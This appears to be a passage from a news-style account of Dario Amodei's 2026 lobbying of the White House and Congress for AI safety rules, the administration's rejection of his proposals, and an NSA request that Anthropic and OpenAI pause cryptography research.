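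Outside auditors could still find problems that a company had missed or preferred to ignore. But the accord did not require a company to stop training a model if an auditor found something alarming, and it did not directly slow development. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

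Amodei did get one sentence he could use later, in which the signatories agreed that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". It did not commit Trump to anything, but it left open the possibility of such rules, which he had spent the month arguing against.

Trump also said that the government might be able to make a deal with OpenAI or Anthropic similar to the one it made for a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A government stake in Anthropic would be strange, since the defence department had declared the company a security risk. Trump made no firm proposal, but he evidently no longer opposed all government business with Anthropic.

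### From the White House to Congress

Amodei was also lobbying Congress. The day before the lunch, he met John Thune, the Senate majority leader, who was promoting a bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. In November he set out what he wanted lawmakers to require of companies building the most advanced models.

His proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait was meant to reduce the risk that AI would speed up its own development faster than people could check the results. He still opposed a general pause.

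In July, AISI had judged the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, to be four to seven months behind on hacking. The wait would be shorter than that, so the United States would probably keep its lead over China after one such wait. A wait for every new generation of models might end that lead, unless China did the same or American companies used the time to improve in other ways.

The White House did not take up the plan. Sacks, who was still advising Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

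The charge is hard to dismiss entirely, because a large company can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. But Amodei was also asking Congress to give the government power over Anthropic, and a company that wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for that.

Trump's friendlier opinion of Amodei had therefore not won the administration's support for Anthropic's policies. By early December, there had been no publicly known second dinner, and Anthropic and the White House had made no agreement beyond the September accord.

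Meanwhile, The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

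The administration had rejected Amodei's call to slow AI, but it was now asking two companies to slow one kind of AI research. Its request was much narrower than his, and a government can consistently want fast AI progress in general and caution about breaking codes. Still, the NSA evidently did not think that winning the race always meant going as fast as possible.

On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. In June, Anthropic had turned down a request to withdraw Fable and received an order the same day. This time it responded jointly with its main competitor and offered part of what the NSA wanted. The agency belongs to the Pentagon, which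 was still telling its contractors that Anthropic was a security risk.
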